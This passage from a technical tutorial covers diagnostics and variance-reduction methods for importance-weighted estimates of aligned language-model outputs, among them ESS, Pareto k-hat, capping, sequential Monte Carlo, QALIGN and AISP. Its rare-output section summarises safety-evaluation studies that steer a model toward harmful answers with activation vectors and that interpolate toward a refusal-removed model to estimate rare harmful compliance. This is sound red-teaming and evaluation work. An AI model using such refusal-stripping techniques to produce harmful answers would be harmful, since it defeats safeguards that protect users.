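A common rule is to treat the estimate as converged once v falls below a tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound. For any ε, there is a sample size of at most ε⁻²·2^(1 + 1/ε³) at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This bound depends only on ε and holds for every base model, every aligned distribution and every score whose root-mean-square value after alignment is at most 1. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate has no such bound, so v must sometimes fall below ε long before the estimate is accurate.

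The proof looks for a sample size at which large weights are probably absent:

1. The normalised weight averages 1, so the areas under the curve P(w ≥ t) between t = 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 8, and so on add up to at most 1. Among the first 1/ε³ or so of these intervals, at least one must have an area below ε³.
2. That interval contains a level t that weights exceed very rarely. A sample of about t/ε² draws has a probability of at most 3ε of containing a weight above ε²·n, which is roughly t.
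3. If no weight exceeds ε²·n, then v is at most ε² times the average of wi·ri². That average has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. Otherwise v is below ε.

For ε = 0.1, the upper limit on n is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem is a theoretical objection. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a limit small enough to reach in practice would suffice. They also have no proof for reweighted averages, which divide by the sum of the weights.

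Their numerical example shows the same failure at realistic sample sizes. It uses the earlier problem of 100 trials, in which alignment raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7. They estimate the average of the constant 1, so the correct answer is 1. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error is large. With 1,000 draws, for example, the estimate is typically between 0.2 and 0.3, with an estimated standard error of around 0.1.

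Dividing by the sum of the weights does not solve the problem in this example. A typical sample of 1,000 gives a reweighted average of about 64 successes with a standard error below 1, but the true average is 70.

A small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. According to the documentation of Stan, a widely used package for statistical modelling, the variance computed from a finite sample is always finite, so the standard error is too small when the true variance is infinite. Wang and colleagues offered small standard errors as evidence that MAP's pilot sample was large enough, but these alone cannot establish that.

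### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights. They average this share over repeated samples of size n and suggest treating n as large enough when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The average is easy to estimate because the share is between 0 and 1. The share can be computed from the raw weights exp(λ·r).

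They prove in general that the average share must be small if the average weight is close to its true value of 1. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, and they consider it too weak for practical use. The converse, that a small share implies an accurate estimate, rests on a heuristic argument:

1. The largest of n weights is typically near the level a that one draw in n exceeds.
2. The sum of the weights is then about n times the aligned probability of a weight up to a.
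3. If n is well below exp(KL), most aligned responses have weights above a, and those with weights up to a mostly have weights close to a.
4. The sum therefore comes mainly from a few responses with weights near a, so the largest of them holds a substantial share.

Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that the hidden response is an exception to this argument, but they prove a version of it for exponential families, which include the aligned distributions, in the limit of large systems. The share then shrinks exponentially with system size if n is above the KL threshold, but not if n is below it. The proof assumes that the average score changes continuously as λ rises, whereas in the hidden-response example the change becomes a sudden jump as N grows.

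The method performs well in their examples. In the 100-trial problem, they averaged the share over 500 samples for each n, and it correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. For random paths that never cross themselves on a 10 × 10 grid, the share was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws, began to fall noticeably around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

This diagnostic is hard to use with language models because a developer with one pilot sample has only one value of the largest weight's share of the total weight. Splitting the sample into ten parts gives ten values, but each applies to a sample size of n/10. A single value is also noisy. If the score is normally distributed and alignment shifts its mean by two standard deviations, the share at n = 2,000 is between about 3% and 15% in four samples out of five. It typically falls to 1% only when n reaches about 70,000, where the standard error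 of the estimated aligned average is 0.06 base standard deviations.

If the largest share is below 1%, the plug-in ESS is guaranteed to be above 100, because the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed the largest share. This does not guarantee anything about the population ESS.

### The entropy of the weights

Let ŵi be a response's share of the total weight. The pilot sample's estimate of the KL divergence is

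KL-hat = Σ ŵi·log(n·ŵi) = log n − H, where H = −Σ ŵi·log ŵi

H is the entropy of the weights. When one response has all the weight, H is zero and KL-hat reaches its maximum, log n, which is 7.6 nats for 2,000 samples. A KL-hat near log n indicates that a handful of responses determine the estimate.

The estimated KL can be well below log n even when the reweighted average is unreliable. For a normally distributed score with a shift of five standard deviations, the true KL is 12.5 nats, but a typical sample of 2,000 gives an estimate of about 5.6. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect KL estimates to fail for much the same reason as variance estimates, because both depend on the accuracy of the importance sampling they are supposed to check.

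For cases where the weights have infinite variance, Sanz-Alonso suggests turning this estimate into another effective sample size, n/exp(KL-hat), which equals exp(H) and also lies between 1 and n. It is never smaller than the usual ESS, because it gives less importance to the largest weights. For the four responses used earlier, it is 3.2, compared with 2.7 for the usual ESS. The formula in his paper has an extra factor of 1/n in the exponent, so it gives at least 1,992 for every sample of 2,000, however uneven the weights are.

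### Pareto smoothing

Pareto smoothing changes the largest weights to make the estimate more stable, and it produces a diagnostic, k-hat, along the way. Vehtari and colleagues start from a result in extreme-value theory: above a high threshold u, many distributions resemble a generalised Pareto distribution, for which

P(w > y given w > u) = (1 + k·(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k)

Here σ sets the scale and k is the tail index. The procedure has five steps:

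1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2·n and 3√n. For n = 2,000, M is 134.
2. Set u to the largest of the remaining weights and fit k and σ to the M weights above it. The fitted k is k-hat.
3. Replace the M weights, from smallest to largest, with the fitted distribution's quantiles at the levels 0.5/M, 1.5/M and so on up to (M − 0.5)/M. These quantiles approximate the expected order statistics, which are the average values of the smallest, second smallest and later members of a sample of M draws.
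4. Cap the new weights at the largest original weight.
5. Compute the reweighted average and its standard error from the new weights, and issue a warning if k-hat exceeds min(1 − 1/log10 n, 0.7).

The replacement weights vary less between samples than the originals, but they introduce some bias. In simulations with exponential distributions, the smoothed estimates always had a lower root-mean-square error than the unsmoothed ones. But smoothing changes only the weights, so the estimate still cannot exceed the highest score in the sample.

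The weights' variance is infinite once the true k reaches 0.5, and their mean is also infinite once k reaches 1. Smoothed estimates remain useful up to about k = 0.7, but their errors shrink more slowly as the sample grows. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many samples, rather than the usual four times.

The limit on k-hat comes from the rate at which the error shrinks. For k well above 0.5, the error of a smoothed estimate is roughly proportional to n^(k − 1). Vehtari and colleagues combine this with a target error of 10% to get a minimum sample size:

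n = 10^(1/(1 − k))

The required sample size is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 100,000 for k = 0.8. For n samples, the limit on k is therefore 1 − 1/log10 n, which is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.70 for 2,000. The limit is capped at 0.7 even for larger samples. Above that value, the bias outweighs the random error at every sample size, and the standard error is too small because it does not include the bias.

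Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), an earlier paper also called *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, used a k-hat limit of 0.7 for every sample size, so older software may issue no warning for a small sample that fails the newer test. In an example from Stan's documentation, 400 draws from a distribution with infinite variance give a k-hat of 0.64, which passes the old limit but exceeds the new limit of 0.62 for that sample size. The minimum sample size for that k-hat is about 560.

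In their 2024 paper, Vehtari and colleagues tested k-hat on models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in breast tumours. They used reweighting to predict how each model would perform if fitted without one of its observations, then refitted the models to find the true errors. Among cases with k-hat above 0.5, the standard errors were accurate up to 0.7 and too small beyond it. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, apply the newer k-hat limit to the harder problem of leaving out a whole group of observations. The target distribution can then be far from the sampled one, and they find that standard Pareto smoothing is often unreliable.

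### What k-hat means when scores are bounded

If the scores are bounded, so are the weights, which means that their variance is finite and their true tail index is never positive. At a given sample size, k-hat can still exceed 0.7 or even 1 because the largest sampled weights are far below the upper limit and look like draws from an unbounded distribution. The developer should therefore not dismiss such a value as a mistake.

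Vehtari and colleagues reweight 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution to a normal distribution in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights are always bounded, which guarantees finite variance, but the guarantee is of no practical help because the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷ in 1,024 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws have non-negligible weight. By 512, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. k-hat rises with the dimension and correctly indicates the failure.

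For a language model, k-hat is therefore best read as describing how the estimate behaves at the current sample size. The weights may have finite variance even if k-hat is 0.8, and k-hat may fall as more samples are drawn. The variance may also be large when k-hat is only 0.3.

The method also assumes that the weights vary continuously, but a yes/no score gives only two possible weights. In the earlier citation example, about 200 of the 2,000 responses cite a source and share the top weight. The 134 weights used in the fit therefore all equal the threshold u, which leaves no tail to fit.

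Estimating k-hat also requires many responses to each prompt. With 128 per prompt, the fit uses 25 weights and the limit for k-hat is 0.53. With 16 per prompt, the fit would use three weights, which is far too few to be meaningful.

The table shows all these diagnostics for a bell-curve score and a typical pilot sample of 2,000, in which the highest scores are at their median positions. The estimated shift and its standard error are in base standard deviations. The k-hat values are approximate.

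| True shift δ | Estimated shift | Population ESS | Plug-in ESS | Largest weight's share | True KL | KL-hat | k-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 990 | 1,010 | 0.6% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 740 | 770 | 0.9% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.89 ± 0.12 | 37 | 95 | 6% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.55 ± 0.18 | 0.25 | 17 | 20% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

At δ = 3, the estimate is too low by 2.5 of its own standard errors. An ESS of 17 suggests a small but usable sample, and KL-hat is less than half of log n. The largest weight's share and k-hat show the problem much more clearly. At δ = 2, k-hat is right at the limit and varies by about 0.15 between samples, so some pilot samples would pass and others would fail.

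For a smooth distribution like this one, the diagnostic values worsen steadily as the shift grows, even where they are inaccurate. The hidden response is more dangerous because the rest of the sample contains no sign of it.

### Checks that add information

The simplest check is to draw new pilot samples. The spread of the estimates from ten independent samples of 2,000 measures the random error without relying on a variance formula. There is an 86% chance that at least one of the ten samples contains the hidden response, and that sample's estimate would be very different from the others. Repeated sampling does not reveal a bias that affects all the estimates equally.

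A developer can detect such a bias by comparing the results from a quarter of the sample, half of it and the whole. An aligned average that keeps rising, or an ESS that keeps falling as a fraction of n, indicates that new responses are still changing the estimates. At δ = 3, the plug-in ESS in the table is 0.85% of n, but the population value is only 0.012%, so the fraction would fall much further as n grows. In an extreme example from Vehtari and colleagues in 2017, the weights had infinite variance. The average weight still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, and the sample variance grew greatly with n.

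The held-out check on λ adds no responses to the pilot sample, so it is less useful for finding what the sample lacks.

Direct samples from the aligned distribution at a moderate λ provide the most relevant new information. The developer measures the value averages at, say, half the intended λ and compares them with the reweighted predictions for that λ. In the hidden-response example, halving λ reduces the hidden response's advantage from a factor of 10,001 to 100. The response then makes up 1% of the aligned distribution, so 2,000 direct samples would contain about 20 copies, compared with an average of 0.2 in 2,000 base-model samples.

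MAP's resampling step needs 16 base-model responses for each of these direct samples, or 32,000 in total, and those would contain the hidden response only about three times. A model trained at half the alignment weight could supply as many samples as needed, but it has to be trained first and may not match the ideal distribution.

### What to report

A developer who publishes reweighted averages should give readers enough information to judge them:

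- the number of prompts, the responses per prompt, the alignment weights and the sampling settings, including any limit on response length;
- for each value, the reweighted average, its standard error, the shift in base standard deviations and the highest observed score;
- the plug-in ESS and the largest weight's share, with a statement of whether the weights were normalised within prompts;
- KL-hat next to its maximum, which is log J when the weights are normalised within prompts;
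- k-hat next to the limit for the number of responses used in the fit, or the reason why no fit was possible;
- the change in each estimate when the sample size doubled, and the spread across fresh samples;
- any averages measured on direct samples, with the value of λ used to generate them.

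## Ways to get stable estimates with fewer samples

A developer whose pilot sample is too small can accept some bias, approach the aligned distribution in stages, or draw responses from a distribution closer to it. Accepting bias only requires reusing the existing scores. The other two options need new responses, and some methods also need the model's token probabilities or internal states. The numerical examples below use a single prompt and scores that follow a bell curve unless they say otherwise.

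### Capping the weights

In 2008 Edward Ionides proposed capping every weight at √n times the mean weight, where n is the number of sampled responses. For 2,000 responses, the cap is about 45 times the mean. The cap rises with n, so its effect shrinks as the sample grows.

At a shift of one standard deviation, the cap affects fewer than 2% of pilot samples of 2,000 responses. At a shift of two, about four responses in each sample exceed the cap, and they represent 18% of the aligned distribution. The capped estimate then has a standard error of only 0.08, but it centres on 1.81 instead of 2. At a shift of three, it centres on 2.29 instead of 3. Typical samples without a cap gave 1.89 and 2.55 at shifts of two and three, so capping reduces the estimate's variation between samples but adds to an existing downward bias.

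When r is the only score in the exponent, capping the weights always biases the average of r towards the base model's. The capped weights never decrease as r rises, so the capped average is at least the base average. The ratio of full to capped weights also never decreases as r rises, so the capped average is at most the aligned average. A developer who solves for λ with capped weights will therefore understate the effect of alignment and choose a λ that is too large. For a score outside the exponent, the bias can have either sign.

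Capping also makes the effective sample size (ESS) unreliable as a warning. If a fraction D of the total weight remains after capping, the plug-in ESS of the capped weights is at least D·√n, or about 40 in the example with a shift of two. The developer should therefore compute ESS and k-hat from the original weights and report how much weight the cap removed. Pareto smoothing serves the same purpose as capping but replaces the largest weights with fitted values. With many prompts, the cap is set separately for each prompt, so a prompt with 16 responses has a cap of four times its mean weight.

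### Lowering the alignment weight

Another option is to reduce λ until ESS reaches a chosen share of n, such as 10%. For a bell curve, this happens at a shift of 1.52. If the intended shift was two, the bias is −0.48, which is larger than the bias from capping. This bias is again towards the base model, since the aligned average never falls as λ rises. The advantage is that the result is an accurate estimate of a clearly defined quantity, the average under a weaker alignment. All the earlier diagnostics apply at the reduced λ, but they still cannot be used to detect responses missing from the sample.

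Estimating the average at several small values of λ and extending the trend can overestimate the average at a large λ. The trend is a straight line if the scores follow a bell curve, but for other distributions it can level off, as MAP's humour average did on OPT-1.3B. A straight line through that average at λ = 0 and λ = 2.53 predicts about 4.5 at λ = 16.44, where the measured average was 2.52.

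### Moving in steps

Suppose a developer has direct samples from the aligned distribution at λ1 and wants an average at λ2. The weights are now exp((λ2 − λ1)·r), and their variance follows

1 + χ² = exp(K(2λ2 − λ1) + K(λ1) − 2K(λ2))

Going from λ1 = 2 to λ2 = 3 therefore depends on the distribution at 4, whereas going from the base model to 3 depends on the distribution at 6. If the distribution is a bell curve, only the size of the step matters. The table gives the total number of draws needed for an ESS of 1,000 at every step when a shift of three is split into equal steps, assuming each step starts from perfect samples.

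| Steps | Shift per step | ESS/n per step | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.0001 | 8.1 million |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 8,200 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 7,000 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 7,700 |

Using several steps doesn't reduce the number of samples needed if the developer reweights the same draws at each step, because multiplying exp(λ1·r) by exp((λ2 − λ1)·r) gives exp(λ2·r), the weight for going to λ2 in one step. Resampling between steps doesn't help either. It copies high-scoring responses and drops others, so the highest score doesn't rise and the number of distinct responses can only fall. It also makes all the weights equal, which resets the plug-in ESS to n without adding any information.

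The intermediate samples must therefore be new, or the developer must move the copies. A move rewrites part of a response and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that leaves the aligned distribution at the current λ unchanged. Sequential Monte Carlo combines these operations:

1. Draw n responses from the base model.
2. Raise λ until the ESS of the incremental weights falls to, say, half of n.
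3. Resample the responses in proportion to those weights.
4. Move each response several times.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until λ reaches its intended value.

Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced around 2001, moves the responses but doesn't resample them. Each response is weighted by the product of its incremental weights. If a bell curve is shifted by δ in S equal steps with perfect moves, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−δ²/S) of the actual one. For δ = 3, that fraction is 5% with three steps and 37% with nine.

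Both methods need new generations at every step and depend on the moves. The developer should record the ESS before each resampling, the share of moves accepted, and the number of original responses that still have descendants. Repeating the whole procedure shows the random error, but if the moves never reach some kind of response, every repetition will miss it.

The same idea works for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes writing a small probability as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each in a series of rising score levels. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six levels, each reached by a tenth of the responses that reached the level before. With 2,000 independent responses per level, the relative standard error would be about 16%. Direct sampling would need 37 million responses for the same precision.

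### Splitting unfinished responses

A developer can also redirect effort while the model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start with N empty responses of weight 1/N and let the original model extend them. At set checkpoints they do the following:

1. Group the unfinished responses into bins according to how likely they seem to end in the rare event.
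2. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places.
3. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights.
4. Divide the bin's total weight W equally among its places.

If a bin has b places and total weight W, a member of weight w gets b·w/W copies on average, each of weight W/b. Its expected total weight is still w, so the final estimate is unbiased however poorly the bins are chosen.

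The bins determine the precision. In the large-sample variance that Liu and colleagues derive, a bin with probability π under the model and a share α of the places contributes in proportion to π²/α. If a bin holds 1% of the probability and gets 20% of the places, its π²/α is 0.0005, compared with 0.01 under direct sampling, where α equals π. For the bin with the other 99%, π²/α rises from 0.99 to 1.23. This allocation reduces the total variance if the small bin contains most of the uncertainty about the rare event.

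The method needs no training, but Liu and colleagues form bins from the model's internal representations, which a developer cannot read through an ordinary API. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on several safety tasks.

The argument for unbiasedness covers any function of the finished response, not just a yes/no event, so a developer could multiply each final weight by exp(λ·r) and compute a reweighted average as usual. The bins would favour unfinished responses that are likely to score highly. One run could serve many values of λ, as a pilot sample does. However, copies that share a beginning are not independent, so only the spread between separate runs gives a reliable standard error.

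### Pooling samples from several alignment weights

Samples collected at different values of λ can all contribute to one estimate. Michael Shirts and John Chodera published the standard method in 2008, for molecular simulation, as the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It treats the pooled responses as draws from a mixture. If nj of them came from alignment weight λj, with normaliser Zj, the weight of a response for a target λ is proportional to

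exp(λ·r) / Σj nj·exp(λj·r)/Zj

The unknown normalisers satisfy

Zk = Σi [ exp(λk·ri) / Σj nj·exp(λj·ri)/Zj ]

where i runs over all the pooled responses. Setting Z to 1 for the base model and iterating these equations gives the rest. Because every distribution in the pool is p0 times a function of the scores, p0 cancels and the method needs only scores.

Suppose we pool 1,000 draws from the base model with 1,000 from a bell curve shifted by one, and the target is shifted by two. No draw's weight can exceed twice what it would be if the whole pool came from the halfway distribution, so 1 + χ² is at most 2e, or about 5.4. The ESS is therefore at least 368, compared with 37 for 2,000 base-model draws. If a share α of the pool comes from the target λ itself, no normalised weight exceeds 1/α, and the ESS is at least α·n, where n is the total number of draws.

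Each prompt has its own normalisers. The formula also assumes exact samples at each λj. Responses from a trained model only approximate such samples, so pooling these responses correctly requires the probability each model gives to each response. ESS and k-hat can still be used to check the pooled weights. Another check is to leave out the samples from one λj, predict its averages from the rest, and compare the predictions with the averages computed directly from its own samples.

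### Markov chain sampling: QALIGN

Faria and Smith avoid importance weights by building a chain of responses that converges to the aligned distribution for one prompt. Their method, QALIGN, starts with a base-model response y and repeats three operations:

1. Pick a position in y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before it and let the base model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min{1, exp(λ·(r(y′) − r(y)))·|y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of y. Otherwise stay at y.

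The general acceptance rule contains the base model's probabilities of both responses and the probabilities of proposing each from the other. The probabilities of the shared beginning cancel, and so do those of the two endings, because the base model proposes them. Of these terms, only the length ratio remains, since each position is chosen with probability 1/|y| in one direction and 1/|y′| in the other. The method therefore doesn't need token probabilities, as long as the developer can ask the model to continue a given text.

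A chain of T steps generates about half as many tokens as T independent responses, but its steps must run in sequence and neighbouring responses are correlated. If the correlation between scores is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, 1,024 steps are worth about 54 direct draws. Reweighting 1,024 independent responses is worth about 190 direct draws at a shift of one and four at a shift of two, for the aligned score's own average. With the same 0.9 factor, the chain also loses 95% of its initial bias in about 29 steps, or about as many tokens as 15 responses, compared with about 1,100 responses for reweighting at a shift of two.

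Nobody knows in general how quickly real chains become independent of their starting point. They improve on independent sampling when a good beginning makes a good ending more likely. If the hidden response in the earlier example shares no useful beginning with any other response, the chain finds it no faster than independent sampling does.

Faria and Smith compared the methods by the accuracy of a final answer chosen from 1,024 samples. They used the instruction-tuned Tülu3-8B-SFT as the base model, with its matching reward model. In their comparison, reweighting means selecting the answer with the largest total importance weight, or the nearest equivalent for open-ended text.

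| Method | Average of five benchmarks | IFEval | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5 | 59.3 | 52.1 |
| Reweighting | 59.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| Unweighted vote | 62.3 | 72.6 | 59.7 |
| QALIGN | 67.1 | 75.4 | 65.0 |
| Preference-trained model, unweighted vote | 65.6 | 76.2 | 63.0 |

Much of QALIGN's lead over reweighting comes from IFEval, an instruction-following test with no single correct answer. On the other four benchmarks, the lead is 3.3 points, and reweighting beats the unweighted vote. These comparisons use equal numbers of samples, so QALIGN generated about half as many tokens.

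The experiment provides less evidence about strong alignment. Faria and Smith tuned λ until the chain accepted about half of its proposals. If each proposal rewrote the whole response and scores followed a bell curve, that acceptance rate would correspond to a shift of only 0.95 standard deviations, at which reweighting gives an effective sample size of 40% of the original. Rewriting only part of a response changes the score less, so the real shift may have been larger. The experiment also measured answer accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about value averages.

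Since the draws are unweighted, k-hat and weight-based ESS don't apply. The developer instead checks the correlation between successive scores, the acceptance rate and the agreement between chains with different starting responses. Each λ needs its own chain, although ordinary reweighting can extend its results to nearby values of λ.

### Adaptive proposals: AISP

When responses come from some other model q, the weight for the aligned distribution becomes

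p0(y|x)·exp(λ·r(x,y)) / q(y|x)

so the developer needs token probabilities from both models. In return, q can be much closer to the target than p0 is. A natural way to improve it is to train q on its own samples in proportion to their normalised weights, which reduces the KL divergence from the target to q. Finke and Thiéry (2019), in *On importance-weighted autoencoders*, argue for this approach in a different class of models. The early rounds still depend on finding some good responses by chance.

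*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) introduces AISP, which adapts random noise instead of a model. AISP adds Gaussian noise to the vector from which the model's last layer computes token scores, then picks the most likely token. After each round of 32 responses, it sets the mean of the noise at each position to a weighted average of the noise sampled there, giving more weight to higher-reward responses. It runs 32 rounds per prompt and returns the highest-reward response.

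With 1,024 responses each, AISP had a higher average reward than standard best-of-n in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and reward model. For Llama-3-8B on the Stanford Human Preferences data, AISP averaged −1.39 and best-of-n −2.38 with one reward model, and −6.17 and −6.42 with the other. The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where the same model and the first reward model gave averages of −2.45 for AISP and −2.62 for best-of-n. For that model and reward model, GPT-4 preferred AISP's response in 51% of comparisons and best-of-n's in 42% on the Stanford data, but preferred each in 41% on Anthropic's dialogues.

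The extra computation is small, but the rounds run one after another. One round took 7.75 seconds, compared with 7.68 for best-of-n with 32 responses. Processing four prompts together, with eight responses per round, took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-n. Sorting the prompts by length reduced the 9.35 seconds to 7.38.

These results concern finding high rewards, not estimating averages. The average reward of the best response out of 1,024 is not the aligned average at any chosen λ. Weighting the final draws would not easily solve the problem, because the new noise distribution is too far from the original. With 128 tokens and a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, the sampling error in a mean of 32 equally weighted draws is alone enough to create a KL divergence of about 8,200 nats between the two. Kanai and colleagues weaken the correction for the shifted mean to keep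 it numerically stable, but this also changes the target. AISP also needs access to the model's last layer. A developer who wants a value average would do better to use AISP's responses to look for high scores that the pilot sample lacks.

### Learned value functions

The aligned distribution can also be sampled one token at a time. Define the value of an unfinished response s as

V(s) = log E0[exp(λ·r) | s]

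The aligned model's probability of a next token is then the base model's probability multiplied by exp(V(after) − V(before)). With the exact V, samples generated this way would not need reweighting. But V at the empty response is log Z(x), so learning V means solving the original estimation problem as well as a version of it for every possible partial response.

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct an imperfect V. At each step it weights a response by the change in exp(V), multiplied by the ratio of base to proposal probabilities, and then resamples. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, train a network to supply exp(V) for models that fill in masked tokens over several passes. Evaluating the network adds less than 5% to the computation for a pass through the base model. Training it requires examples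 from the aligned distribution. Kim and colleagues found that getting these by reweighting base-model samples gave high variance, and that resampling at intermediate steps reduced it. ESS at each step is still useful, with the same caution about responses that the method never generates.

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a learned V to accept or reject each generation step. Their method only needs to be able to sample steps from the base model. On a diffusion language model with one fixed prompt, it matched the alignment of best-of-n with 20–40% fewer queries.

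Their procedure does not correct errors in V. They bound the resulting error in the response probabilities by exp(2B)/2 times the total root-mean-square error of V, where B is the largest absolute value of λ·r. For MAP's joint palette on Llama2-7B-chat, B is at least 5.4, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 in the response probabilities would require an error in V below about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the developer needs direct tests to know.

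### Estimating rare outputs

The clearest recent gains from choosing a better sampling distribution come from work on rare harmful outputs. The target in this work is usually an existing model, so the weight of a response is its probability under that model divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early comparison of methods, sampled inputs rather than responses and found that importance sampling had the lowest average losses. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, such methods often find no input that triggers the rarest targets, so their estimates fall to zero.

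*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples responses from a deliberately less safe version of the target model, made by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common. It brings this proposal closer to the target by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the target after the first few tokens. After the switch, the token ratios are all 1, so the rest of a long response adds no variance. The paper uses a weighted trial sample to choose the settings, favouring those that give high probability to the harmful responses found.

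The estimates match those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Such estimates are needed because checking only a model's most likely answer can miss harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

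Mixing the base and target models at every token can still produce very large weights. Even if 90% of each token's probability comes from the target model, a 500-token response can have a weight as large as 0.9⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²³. Choosing one model at random for each whole response, with the target chosen 10% of the time, limits every weight to 10.

Pernice and Aranguri, in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use extrapolation instead of weights. They interpolate between the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rates below 50%, and extend the line to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling to distinguish requests that the original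 model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. It also performed better than importance sampling from the modified version.

That test measures ranking, so the score would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may fail elsewhere. The fit's residuals can reveal curvature in the measured range but not beyond it. Weighted estimates don't assume a straight line, and the developer can check them with ESS, k-hat and repeated samples. For a rare output, the developer should base these checks on the harmful responses alone, since only they contribute to the estimate.

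To predict a rare output's rate after further alignment, the developer multiplies each weight by exp(λ·r) and divides by the sum of the weights. The sample must then include both ordinary and harmful responses, because both contribute to the sum. Sampling from a mixture of the base model and the unsafe proposal provides both.

### When a trained model is cheaper

Sampling directly from a trained model takes 400 responses for a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, whatever the shift. Faria and Smith put the preference training of their 8-billion-parameter comparison model at about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes about two more. At 500 tokens per response, training therefore takes as much compute as generating and scoring about 1.1 million responses. Reweighting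 that many base-model responses gives the same standard error at a shift of about 2.4. At larger shifts, training takes less compute than reweighting for a single prompt and a single λ.

The choice between reweighting and training depends partly on the developer's plans. Comparing 50 sets of alignment weights would take 50 training runs, but reweighting would need only one pilot sample. A developer who intends to train at a particular λ anyway needs only the 400 additional responses from the trained model, which also measure any failure to reach the ideal distribution. Reweighting needs enough responses to each prompt, so with many prompts, training becomes the more efficient option at a smaller shift.
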